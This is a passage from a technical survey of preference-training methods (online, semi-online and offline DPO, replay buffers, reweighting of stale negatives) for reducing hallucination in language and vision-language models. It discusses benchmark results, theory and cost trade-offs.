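| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
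| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 / 32.0 | 21.3 / 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 / 39.4 | 38.3 / 38.2 |
| Semi-online, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 / 61.1 | 59.4 / 43.0 |
| Semi-online, $s = 5$ | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 78.7 / 58.5 | 60.7 / 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 / 62.8 | 60.1 / 50.4 |
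| GRPO, online | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 / 59.1 | 55.0 / 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500, and between a quarter and a half on AlpacaEval, depending on the judge. Among the refreshed runs, scores did not consistently fall as $s$ grew. Their differences on Math500 are about as large as the standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points, which reflect repeated answers by one trained model, not repeated training runs. The clearest exception is Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where $s = 10$ scored 7 points below online DPO.

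These results support refreshing in general, but they don't isolate the effect of refreshing the negatives, because the generator also wrote the preferred responses. The mathematics comparison is also confounded because Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model during the semi-online and online DPO runs but kept it fixed in the offline run. In the chat runs the reference model was always fixed, and the gap was still large. But the chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each made about 48 passes through the set. Offline DPO would have trained on the same pairs up to 48 times, although choosing the best checkpoint on held-out prompts limits the harm from this repetition. A larger set of prompts might have narrowed the gap.

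An interval of 100 updates worked for mathematics but was too unstable for chat, where it covers about three passes through the prompts. The chat runs also used a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of the value for mathematics, so the policy may have moved further in 100 updates. If so, the number of updates is a poor measure of how stale a response is, and a developer can't assume that a value of $s$ from another setup will work.

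Frequent refreshing also caused problems. In mathematics, online DPO with a fixed reference model sometimes collapsed into very short responses, and its reward on held-out problems fell. Short solutions were more often correct at the start of training, so the pairs taught the model to be brief as well as correct. Hallucination training could fail in the same way, because responses without hallucinations also tend to be shorter. In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores.

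Lanchantin and colleagues also saw sudden divergence in DPO runs. They reduced it by raising epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser that keeps steps small when gradients are close to zero. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, fell sharply in all the refreshed mathematics runs, and adding a loss term to maintain it did not work reliably. In hallucination training, a generator with low entropy would produce less varied errors, although OViP's samples became slightly more varied during training.

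A model can also improve on the judged task while getting worse at others. Online DPO on chat alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and math together raised it to 57.3%.

### Refreshing in rounds

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) refreshes hallucination data in four rounds with LLaVA-1.5-7B. In each round, the latest model answers 4,000 prompts several times, changing only the random seed. A language model splits each response into single claims, and LLaVA-NeXT, a 34-billion-parameter vision-language model, answers a yes-or-no question about each claim. In each pair, the response with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. The method keeps at most two pairs per prompt and drops pairs whose preferred response is too short, so that the average lengths of preferred responses and negatives differ by less than one word.

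Each round then trains for four passes, with 8 pairs per update. Two pairs for every prompt would mean 4,000 updates per round, 40 times the longest finite interval that Lanchantin and colleagues tested. In the fourth pass, the model would be training on responses it generated at least 3,000 updates earlier.

The share of responses with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. But the main experiments don't show how much the rounds contributed. A suitable control would have the original model answer all 16,000 prompts before training and then train for the same number of updates.

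Another result from Yu, Zhang and colleagues suggests that useful data need not come from the model being trained. They trained four other vision-language models on the preference pairs from the first round of training OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model. Hallucination fell in all four, and in some it fell by more than it had in OmniLMM, perhaps because those models had more errors to remove.

Meta ran Llama 3's general preference training in six rounds and collected new human annotations in each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). DPO used only the latest batches of preference data, while the reward model trained on all of them. This makes sense because a reward model can still learn from an old comparison which of two responses is better, even if the policy would no longer write either.

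When people label the responses, later rounds can also become less informative. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches totalling more than a million comparisons. As the models supplying the responses improved, annotators rated many more pairs as nearly equal. A hallucination project would face a similar problem if its later models made only small errors that annotators could easily miss.

### Buffers and averaged generators

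A buffer stores pairs between generation and training. OViP uses its experience buffer mainly to fill batches, since some prompts yield several pairs and others none. Liu and colleagues save surplus pairs for later updates, so a pair may be slightly old by the time it is used, but the method does not aim to reuse pairs.

*Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) deliberately reuses old pairs. Its method, SAPO, keeps 2,000 pairs in a replay buffer and discards the oldest as new ones arrive. Each update draws a random batch, favoring pairs the policy has trained on less often. If every update added 16 new pairs, for example, a pair would stay in the buffer for 125 updates.

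SAPO's generator is a moving average of recent policies, which changes more smoothly than the policy itself:

$$
\theta_{\text{gen}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{gen}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta
$$

$\theta$ is the policy's parameters. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and averaging every two updates, the current policy contributes half of the generator's weights, the policy from two updates earlier contributes a quarter, and so on. The generator's weights are therefore only about two updates old on average, so most of the staleness in SAPO comes from the buffer.

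To make a negative, SAPO cuts the preferred response at a random point, has the generator write a new segment of up to 256 tokens, and adds the original ending. In one example, the original text correctly says that cells release energy by breaking down ATP, but the new segment describes ATP as a reserve for when other sources run out. SAPO has no judge, so it treats the new segment as a negative even when it is as accurate as the original. This would happen more often as the model improved.

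With Llama-3-8B, SAPO scored 50.4 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 36.7 for a version that sampled from the current policy. SAPO's average on six general benchmarks was 67.4 against 66.0, and its conversation score was almost the same (7.45 against 7.49). Yin, Wang and colleagues attribute the other version's lower scores to volatility in the policy and its data. The comparison doesn't show whether the averaged generator or the buffer made the difference, and it didn't measure hallucination. The results also differ from those of Lanchantin and colleagues, whose online runs did about as well as their semi-online ones. This may be because a checker or reward model ranked the responses in those runs, whereas SAPO uses every generated segment as a negative.

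### Updating the reference model

Refreshing the negatives does not require replacing the reference model, but many iterative methods do both at once. Copying the policy into the reference model resets every pair's implicit reward margin to 0, its value at the first update.

An old pair that had reached a margin of 3 has ten times as much weight after the copy, even though the policy's probabilities have not changed. If the negative is stale, DPO again pushes down hard on a response that the policy hardly ever gives, which can cause squeezing. A developer who updates the reference model therefore has a good reason to replace the old negatives at the same time.

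Repeated reference updates also weaken the limit on how far the policy can move. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show what happens if each of $K$ rounds fully solves the preference objective with the previous policy as the reference:

$$
\pi_K(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)
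$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $r$ is the reward. This is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $K$. Suppose two accurate descriptions start out equally likely, but the judge scores one 0.1 higher because it is shorter. With $\beta = 0.1$, the shorter one's share of their combined probability is 73% after one round and 98% after four. The same process would make real errors rarer, but it also amplifies small biases in the judge and makes the model's answers less varied. For this reason, Kim, Yun and colleagues recommend keeping the original reference model for online DPO.

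They tested the argument with REBEL, a method that fits the policy's log-probability ratios to differences in reward and uses the previous policy as its reference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 40.8% after the first round to 43.8% after the third, then fell to 42.9% after the fifth. A corrected version, which subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already learned, reached 44.1% in the fifth round. But the differences are small, and the two methods used different regularisation settings.

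Other experiments favour updating the reference model. When Yin, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with SAPO and DPO, it scored 44.3 on IFEval with a fixed reference model, 47.1 with periodic copies of the policy, and 48.3 with a moving average. Mistral-7B scored 41.1, 41.5 and 44.6 respectively. Lanchantin and colleagues found that updating the reference model prevented the collapse in length on mathematics. Updating may therefore help over a few rounds, but in a longer run the developer would need to check that answers remain varied and complete.

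### What repeated sampling can gain in theory

The main argument of Kim, Yun and colleagues concerns coverage, which measures how well samples from one policy reveal the differences that matter to another. They represent each response by a vector of features. If $\pi^*$ is the target policy and $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ is the covariance of the features under the sampling policy $\pi$, coverage is the smallest $C$ for which

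$$
v^\top \mathbb{V}(\pi^*)\,v \;\le\; C\; v^\top \mathbb{V}(\pi)\,v \quad \text{for every direction } v
$$

A smaller $C$ is better. Suppose the target policy picks each of two answers half the time, for a variance of 0.25. If the starting policy gives one of them only 1% of the time, its variance is 0.0099 and $C$ is about 25. If a first round of training raises that answer to 20%, $C$ falls to 1.6, and the next batch of the same size carries much more information. Training on that batch improves the policy, which then generates better data for the following round.

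Any learner that uses only samples from the starting policy needs a number of samples that grows as $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. For on-policy DPO, the total grows as the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, ignoring constants and smaller factors. $R$ limits how far the target can be from the starting policy, and $C$ is now the worst coverage within that distance of the target. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first formula gives a million samples and the second about 39,000.

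The result assumes that labels follow the true preferences, that the policy is a softmax over linear features, and that this kind of policy can represent the target exactly. It also requires a large enough batch in each round, roughly in proportion to $C$, so the guarantee doesn't cover refreshing very often with little data. Under a stronger assumption about coverage, the theory suggests collecting more samples early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

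The proof also concerns both responses in each pair. Coverage improves because the sampler moves closer to the target policy, not because it produces more of the policy's latest errors. So the theory supports resampling whole pairs, but it doesn't predict how much a developer would gain by replacing only the negatives.

Kim, Yun and colleagues also compared fresh data with repeated use of the first round's data in a summarisation test with the text model Pythia-1.4B. Five rounds of fresh pairs steadily improved the model. Five passes over the first round's pairs improved it early on, but performance declined after the first pass. These results are averages over five training runs.

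In a chat test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three rounds with fresh pairs gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for three passes over fixed pairs. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the fixed pairs scored higher (57.2 against 55.5). TruthfulQA is the closest of these benchmarks to a hallucination test, so an improvement in general chat may not carry over to factual accuracy.

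### Counting the cost

The number of responses to generate is

$$
N = \frac{U\,B\,k}{q\,R}
$$

where $U$ is the number of updates, $B$ the number of pairs per update, $k$ the number of responses per prompt, $q$ the average number of usable pairs per prompt, and $R$ now the number of times the policy trains on each pair. The refresh interval does not appear. In the combined runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, about half of the mathematics prompts gave no usable pair. With at most one pair per prompt, that makes $q$ about 0.5 and doubles the number of responses needed. Training on each pair four times, as RLAIF-V does, divides the number by four but leaves the policy with older data.

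OViP's dataset contains 8,730 stored training samples with 4,013 distinct combinations of image and question. Generating 16 responses for each combination takes

$$
4{,}013 \times 16 = 64{,}208
$$

responses per pass, and the judge has to score every one. If a pass visits all 8,730 samples separately, the total is 139,680. With the stored dataset, both responses in every pair already exist, so training needs no generation or judging at all.

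An OViP training run took about 17 hours on seven GPUs, or 119 GPU-hours. Four GPUs trained the policy, one ran the text model that judges responses, and two generated the negative images. Sampling took the most time, apart from the gradient computation and other work after the forward pass, because the model generates its responses one token at a time. On a machine with eight GPUs, RLAIF-V took 48 hours to collect the data for its 7-billion-parameter model and 6 hours to train it.

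If the judge is a trained reward model, it may also need retraining as the policy changes. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes retraining as time-consuming and instead has a language model score each response directly from 1 to 10, which avoids retraining but requires running a language model on every response.

Refreshing also makes a run harder to reproduce. Two developers with the same fixed dataset can train on identical pairs, but when the data is refreshed, a different random seed or a new version of the judge changes the pairs. This changes the policy, which then generates different responses. Saving every response with its score, prompt and generator checkpoint would preserve a record of the data. At about 500 characters each, 64,208 responses take up about 32 megabytes without images. But if another developer trains a different model on that record, the data is again fixed and off-policy.

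Human review is also harder because an online run uses each pair almost as soon as it exists. With a fixed dataset, people can check the pairs and remove bad labels before training. At 30 seconds per response, checking all 64,208 would take 535 hours. Checking a random 1% would take a little over five hours and could reveal common labelling errors, but would probably miss rare ones. Training in rounds gives reviewers time to inspect the next batch before the policy trains on it.

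### Signs that a refresh is due

All the methods above refresh on a preset schedule. A developer could instead monitor training and refresh when the stored negatives seem out of date. The table lists three possible signs of this.

| Sign | How to measure it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The stored negatives become less likely | Their log-probability under the current policy | Experiments measured the change, but its use as a trigger is an inference |
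| Margins grow without better held-out results | The average margin, next to hallucination and coverage on new prompts | Inference |
| New samples contain errors that the stored set lacks | The types of error in newly judged samples | Inference |

The first sign takes the least extra computation to check, because DPO already computes these log-probabilities. It can mislead in both directions. A policy may stop using a stored wording but keep making the error, as the rephrasing experiments of Ren and Sutherland suggest. Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on 227 examples outside the training set, where the average log-probability per token of the dataset's negatives rose from −1.23 to −1.17 after both offline and online DPO. For a response of 100 tokens, that makes the exact text about 400 times as likely. Negatives from the training set and from held-out prompts can therefore behave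 differently, so a developer should measure both.

Growing margins mean the policy is separating the stored pairs more strongly. If hallucination on new prompts does not also fall, the pairs may have become redundant. In the summarisation runs of Kim, Yun and colleagues, performance with reused pairs declined after the first pass. This fits that explanation, but they compared win rates and rewards, not margins. Wrong labels or overfitting to a small set of prompts could also make margins grow without reducing hallucination, and new samples might not help if the judge or the prompts stay the same.

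Looking for new errors is the most direct check. In the earlier example with four possible answers, training changed the mix of wrong answers from 71% A, 21% B and 7% D to 25% A, 56% B and 19% D. Adding up the smaller of the two shares for each error gives an overlap of 54%. For real hallucinations, the check needs broader categories, such as invented objects, wrong colours and wrong counts, and a judge that can recognise all of them.

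This check requires more samples as the policy improves. At the start of the example, the policy answers wrongly 70% of the time, so finding 50 errors takes about 70 samples. After training, it answers wrongly 10.8% of the time, and finding 50 errors takes about 460 samples.

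## Reweighting old negatives instead of replacing them

A developer who lacks the resources to generate and judge new responses can keep the stored pairs and change how much each one counts. DPO's sigmoid factor already does this to some extent, but it can shrink too slowly, as in the example with four possible answers. Several methods therefore add a second factor, computed from the policy's current probabilities with almost no extra computation.

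### Cooling-Weighted DPO

Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, introduce Cooling-Weighted DPO (CW-DPO), which weakens the push on negatives that the policy already finds unlikely. The weight is

$$
w_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)
$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the current policy gives the negative. The floor sets the point at which the weight is one half, and $\tau$ sets how gradually the weight changes around it. The weight applies only to the negative's term in the loss:

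$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CW-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w) - w_c \log\rho(y_l)]\big)
$$

An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, sets the floor to −3 and $\tau$ to 1 by default. LLaVA-1.5-7B's own samples have an average log-probability of about −0.9 per token, and a negative with that average gets a weight of $\sigma(2.1) = 0.89$. A negative with an average of −6, where a typical token has a probability of 0.25%, gets a weight of $\sigma(-3) = 0.05$.

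The average can hide a stale error in a long response. Suppose a description has 99 ordinary tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, plus the invented "bench". If training cuts the probability of "bench" from 0.3 to 0.00001, the average only falls from −0.51 to −0.61, and the weight stays at 0.92. In a caption of ten tokens, the same change would lower the weight from 0.92 to 0.80. The cooling weight therefore detects responses that are improbable throughout better than descriptions with a single outdated mistake, which are common in hallucination data.

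Before preference training, CW-DPO has a smoothing stage. It fine-tunes the model on preferred captions and adds a penalty that involves the negatives:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\; C + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)
$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $C = 4$, averaging the log-probabilities over each batch. Zhang and colleagues want this stage to prevent overconfidence and to stop the model from giving wrong captions almost no probability. But the formula penalises negatives for being too likely, and it does nothing to keep them from becoming less likely. If it uses the log-probability of the whole caption, as written, the penalty would seldom apply at all, since even a ten-token caption at −0.9 per token has a log-probability of −9. In their experiment, the smoothed model did keep a more varied output distribution than one with ordinary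 fine-tuning, but the formula does not explain why.

### How much the cooling weight contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested CW-DPO on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model than those in most hallucination experiments. They used 75% of the data for the smoothing stage and 25% for preference training, with negatives that GPT-4o made by slightly altering correct captions. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, CW-DPO reached 74.6%, compared with 71.1% for DPO. They did not report results on a hallucination benchmark. Their main captioning measure was CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches human-written captions, and a caption can score well on it even if it contains an invented object.

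The table combines CIDEr scores on MSCOCO from the two versions of the paper.

| Training | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Full CW-DPO | 142.6 |
| Constant weight instead of the cooling weight | 141.5 |
| Smoothing stage only, no preference training | 140.7 |
| Smoothing, then Focal-DPO, which reweights whole pairs | 140.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning instead of smoothing, then CW-DPO | 138.9 |
| No first stage, only CW-DPO | 137.6 |
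| Very easy negatives left in | 137.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then DPO | 137.2 |

These results don't support the claim in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* that the cooling weight is the main source of the improvement. Using a constant weight lowered the score by 1.1 points, whereas replacing the smoothing stage with ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 3.7. Leaving in very easy negatives lowered it by 5.2, which is surprising because the cooling weight should already have suppressed their effect. The listed training procedure has no separate filtering step, so it is unclear what this run changed. Moving the floor between −5 and −2 changed the score by at most 0.8 points.

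The experiments also don't compare reweighting with refreshing. The paper recommends on-policy negatives, but the listed procedure takes every pair from a stored dataset. In the closest test, the smoothed model generated five captions for each image before preference training, and a random one was used as the negative, provided it differed from the reference caption. CW-DPO scored 140.8 with these negatives and 142.6 with GPT-4o's, while DPO scored 135.5 and 137.2. The model's own captions may have done worse because no judge checked them, so an accurate caption with different wording could become a negative.

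CW-DPO led DPO by about the same margin with both kinds of negative (5.3 and 5.4 points). But the DPO score of 137.2 also appears in another comparison, where DPO followed ordinary fine-tuning. The lead probably includes the benefit of smoothing, so it can't be attributed to the weight alone.

### Gradient-Gated DPO

Mouiche and Bahi use a similar factor, which they call a gate, in Gradient-Gated DPO (Gate-DPO):

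$$
g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\big)
$$

This weight multiplies the negative's term in the loss, as $w_c$ does. In one version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the negative's token probabilities, with $\tau = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 50$. In the other, $s$ is the 10th percentile of those probabilities, with $\tau = 0.005$.

The first version drops toward 0 more sharply than the cooling weight. At an average log-probability of −0.9 per token, the gate is almost exactly 1. At −3 it is 0.08, while the cooling weight is 0.50, and at −6 it is 0.01. The second version never falls below 0.44, because $s$ can't be negative and $\sigma(-50 \times 0.005) = 0.44$. It is meant to detect unlikely passages that an average would hide, but one improbable word among 100 barely changes $s$, so it too would miss the outdated "bench".

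A gate also strengthens the push on the preferred response. Suppose training has lowered the negative's log-probability by 30 and left the preferred response unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary DPO has a margin of 3 and scales the push on both responses by a sigmoid factor of 0.05. A gate of 0.05 reduces the margin to 0.15, which raises the factor to 0.46. The push on the preferred response becomes about ten times as strong, while the push on the negative falls only by half, to $0.05 \times 0.46 = 0.02$. The cooling weight has the same side effect, so both methods turn a pair with an unlikely negative into something close to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response.

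Mouiche and Bahi tested Gate-DPO on four text models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, using fixed pairs from Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. The table shows changes in average log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, where ordinary DPO caused a strong squeezing effect.

| Method | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
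| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tenth | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |

Cal-DPO, which adds terms to the loss that pull each response's implicit reward towards a fixed target, achieved most of the same improvement without a gate. Preferred responses gained probability under Gate-DPO in all eight combinations of model and dataset, although some models had little squeezing to correct. On Anthropic-HH, for example, ordinary DPO lowered the preferred responses' log-probability by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. The gate added less than 5% to training time.

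These measurements show that the gate changes how the models distribute probability, but there is much less evidence that it improves responses. Mouiche and Bahi compared gated models with their ungated counterparts on 30 prompts, asking GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 which response was closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated models won 52.0% to 68.7% of the time across 32 comparisons. With 30 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 9 percentage points, so most of these results could be due to chance. The comparisons also share prompts, which makes their agreement less informative. Both kinds of model often got stuck repeating words.

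A weak gate value can let a rejected response become more likely during training. In one LLaMA-7B run with extra fine-tuning beforehand, the rejected responses' log-probability rose by 2.17, which makes a response about nine times as likely. Mouiche and Bahi suggest that training on the preferred response also raises the probability of similar rejected ones once the gate has weakened the training signal against them. This risk could be larger in hallucination data, where the preferred and rejected descriptions may differ by one object. Mouiche and Bahi did not test hallucination or compare the gate with fresh negatives.

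### Weighting pairs by the chance of a tie

Yu and colleagues reweight the whole pair according to its implicit reward margin $m$. They use the Rao–Kupper model, which extends the usual model of pairwise preferences by allowing ties. Its parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are, and the probability of a tie is

$$
p_{\text{tie}} = \frac{\nu^2 - 1}{(1+\nu e^{m})(1+\nu e^{-m})}
$$

Each pair's loss is multiplied by $p_{\text{tie}} + 2/(\nu+1)$, with no gradient passing through this weight. With $\nu = 3$, a pair at zero margin has a tie probability of $8/16 = 0.5$ and a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.61 at a margin of 3 or −3 and approaches 0.5 as the margin grows in either direction and a tie becomes very unlikely.

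The tie-based weight changes the update more for pairs that the policy orders wrongly than for pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin. At a margin of 3, it lowers the sigmoid factor from 0.05 in ordinary DPO to 0.03. At −3, it lowers the factor from 0.95 to 0.58, close to the 0.50 at zero margin. The method therefore limits the damage from a wrong label, which fits one of its stated purposes, but adds little protection against stale negatives. It also scales both halves of the update equally, so the balance between the preferred response and the negative stays the same.

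In a test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the weight raised the sentence-level CHAIR score on Object HalBench from 12.33 to 13.67, or from 37 to 41 responses with a hallucinated object across 300 images. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 30% to 34%, or about four more of its 96 answers. Reweighting did better on both benchmarks, but the differences are small enough that another training run could give a different result. Both versions used new responses from the updated model, so the test shows what reweighting adds to a refreshed dataset. Replacing the model's own preferred responses with reference answers made a much larger difference than removing the weight.

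### What a weight cannot add

The four-answer example shows what happens when a weight silences a stale negative. For one choice with independent logits, the update for C over A with weight $w$ on the negative is

$$
(e_C - p) - w\,(e_A - p) = w\,(e_C - e_A) + (1-w)(e_C - p)
$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary DPO update, and the second is fine-tuning on C. After the earlier training, the policy outputs C 89% of the time, B 6%, A 3% and D 2%. Ignoring the sigmoid factor, a small step of size $s$ raises the log-odds of C over B by $s$ if the stale pair keeps its full weight, but by only $0.17s$ if the weight on A is zero. A fresh pair with B as the negative raises the same log-odds by $2s$.

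Down-weighting A slows learning here because squeezing does not occur in this simple setting. It may be worthwhile for longer responses, but it still gives the model no signal that B is wrong.

If the dataset also contains B, reweighting can increase B's share of the training weight. In a set sampled before training, the cooling weights for the single-token answers A, B and D are now 0.35, 0.55 and 0.29. A's share of the total weight on negatives falls from 71% to 65% and B's rises from 21% to 30%, but A now makes up 25% of the policy's errors and B makes up 56%. Weights designed to match those shares could correct the difference, but for real hallucinations the developer would need new samples to estimate the shares. Reweighting also can't supply examples of errors that are missing from the dataset.

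### Using a learned weight to decide where to sample

A weight can also help a developer choose which prompts need new responses. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed MetaAPO for this purpose in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*. The method starts with stored pairs.

1. The method scores each stored pair by $\log\sigma(m)$, so a larger margin gives a higher score.
2. A small neural network turns the score into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1.
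3. With probability $1-w$, the current policy writes eight new responses to the prompt. A reward model ranks them, and the method forms a fresh pair.
4. The policy trains on both pairs, with weight $w$ on the stored pair's loss and $1-w$ on the fresh pair's.
5. Every eight updates, the network learns from recent pairs. It lowers $w$ if the policy scores the fresh pair higher than the stored one, and raises $w$ if it scores the stored pair higher.

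With a weight of $w = 0.3$, a prompt has a 70% chance of receiving new responses. If it does, the fresh pair contributes 70% of the combined loss. If it doesn't, the published pseudocode leaves the prompt and its stored pair out of that training round. The stored pair's average contribution is therefore $w(1-w)$, which is largest at $w = 0.5$ and close to zero for the pairs to which the network gives the highest weights.

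Yang, Xu and colleagues trained two text models on UltraFeedback and tested them on general chat. With Llama-3.1-8B, MetaAPO won 47.5% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 43.8% for online DPO and 18.2% for DPO on fixed pairs. It generated new responses for only 58% of the prompts and took about half as long as online DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, its lead over online DPO was smaller (49.1% to 48.3%).

Further tests with Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the weights in the loss mattered more than the choice of prompts. Sampling for every prompt while keeping the learned weights in the loss gave a win rate of 46.1%. Choosing half the prompts at random gave 42.6%. Keeping the learned choice of prompts but giving stored and fresh pairs equal weight lowered the win rate to 39.3%, below that of online DPO without stored pairs. Replacing the network with a fixed formula gave 43.1%.

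The network's training rule may not suit hallucination. It favours whichever pair the policy already separates better, whereas Yu and colleagues take a large margin to mean that little remains to learn. The network's only input is the stored pair's score, so it cannot detect a new error on that prompt. In the four-answer example, the score for C over A rises as B becomes the main error. Yang, Xu and colleagues found that pairs with higher scores tend to get larger weights, so this prompt would become less likely to receive the new samples that could reveal B.

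## Experiments on image description and visual questions

To isolate the effect of refreshing, an experiment would train two copies of a model on the same prompts and preferred responses, with the same loss. One copy would learn from negatives that the current policy generates during training, and the other from negatives that the original model generated beforehand by the same method. Most comparisons on image tasks also change something else, usually the preferred responses.

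### Refreshing only the negatives

Amirloo and colleagues come closest to this design. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO on 5,000 examples from POVID, always using the original correct answer as the preferred response. In the offline run, the model generated all the negatives in advance with BDHS, the method that hides most of the image. In the online run, the current policy generated them during training. They repeated both runs with GPT-4V's stored errors as additional negatives.

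| Negatives | MMHal-Bench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 2.75 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 68.1 |
| BDHS, stored | 2.71 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 75.6 |
| BDHS, refreshed | 2.99 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4V, stored | 2.93 | 88.2 | 81.9 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4V and BDHS, both stored | 2.72 | 88.6 | 85.4 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4V stored, BDHS refreshed | 2.81 | 88.4 | 84.0 | 74.0 |

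A judge with access to the image grades MMHal-Bench answers from 0 to 6. LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild (LLaVA-Bench) uses 60 open-ended questions to measure how useful the answers are in general. Object recall measures coverage using MSCOCO's labels.

Refreshing raised the MMHal-Bench grade by 0.28 when BDHS supplied all the negatives and by 0.09 when GPT-4V supplied half. LLaVA-Bench scores and object recall fell slightly both times. These differences are small compared with the noise in the measurements. Amirloo and colleagues list the untrained model's LLaVA-Bench score as 80.9 in one place and 79.0 in another, so a drop of 1.3 points is weak evidence of a real decline. POPE scores hardly differ between the runs. The researchers checked 100 answers that POPE had marked wrong and found that about a fifth of the benchmark's labels for them were incorrect or disputable, which may explain why most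 of their models scored between 86% and 88%.

Two features of the experiment make even the larger MMHal-Bench gain hard to interpret. First, the researchers tried several learning rates, batch sizes and values of $\beta$ and reported the best result for each method, so the offline and online runs may also differ in these settings. Second, they trained for three, five or seven passes through the data. The policy saw the same negative for each example on every pass in the offline run but a new one each time in the online run, so some of the gain could come from the greater variety of negatives.

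The model trained on stored GPT-4V errors scored almost as well on MMHal-Bench as the one trained on refreshed BDHS negatives (2.93 against 2.99), although it had lower object recall. The experiment also tested only induced errors, which the policy may rarely make when given the full image.

### Refreshing whole pairs

In another set of runs, Amirloo and colleagues refreshed both responses. The policy generated two answers to each prompt, and LLaVA-1.6-34B selected the better one. They also tried a mixed version in which each training example was equally likely to use the stored pair or a new one.

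| Prompts from | Pairs | MMHal-Bench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | Stored | 3.07 | 88.1 | 78.6 | 73.5 |
| POVID | New | 2.94 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 68.5 |
| POVID | Mixed | 3.10 | 88.0 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| RLHF-V | Stored | 3.26 | 83.9 | 70.6 | 64.3 |
| RLHF-V | New | 3.27 | 85.4 | 79.7 | 68.1 |
| RLHF-V | Mixed | 3.16 | 85.6 | 78.5 | 67.8 |

The result depends on which stored data the new pairs replace. POVID's stored pairs target hallucination directly, and they beat new pairs on MMHal-Bench, POPE and object recall. New pairs did better on LLaVA-Bench, and mixing the two kept most of both advantages. With RLHF-V, the stored pairs made the model much less useful on LLaVA-Bench. New pairs avoided most of that damage but did not change the MMHal-Bench grade, and mixing in stored pairs brought no clear benefit.

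The benefit of the new pairs also depended on a strong judge. When LLaVA-1.6-7B itself judged the responses to the POVID prompts, the MMHal-Bench grade was 2.72, slightly below the untrained model's 2.75.

### OViP and its composite score

Liu and colleagues found a larger benefit with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their main measure, the Hallucination Reduction Index (HRI), combines five scores: F1 for descriptions on AMBER and on Object HalBench, the grades on MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench, and F1 on AMBER's 14,216 yes-or-no questions. The formula is

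$$
\text{HRI} = 2\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{a_i - b_i}{r_i - b_i}
$$

where $a_i$ is the trained model's score on benchmark $i$, $b_i$ is the untrained model's score and $r_i$ is a reference score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the reference scores are those of OViP after two passes through the data, so that version scores exactly 10 by construction.

| Training | HRI | CHAIR (AMBER) | Coverage (AMBER) | General tests |
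|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 1.65 | 3.7 | 48.9 | −3.86 |
| Iterative DPO | 1.31 | 3.9 | 48.7 | −2.98 |
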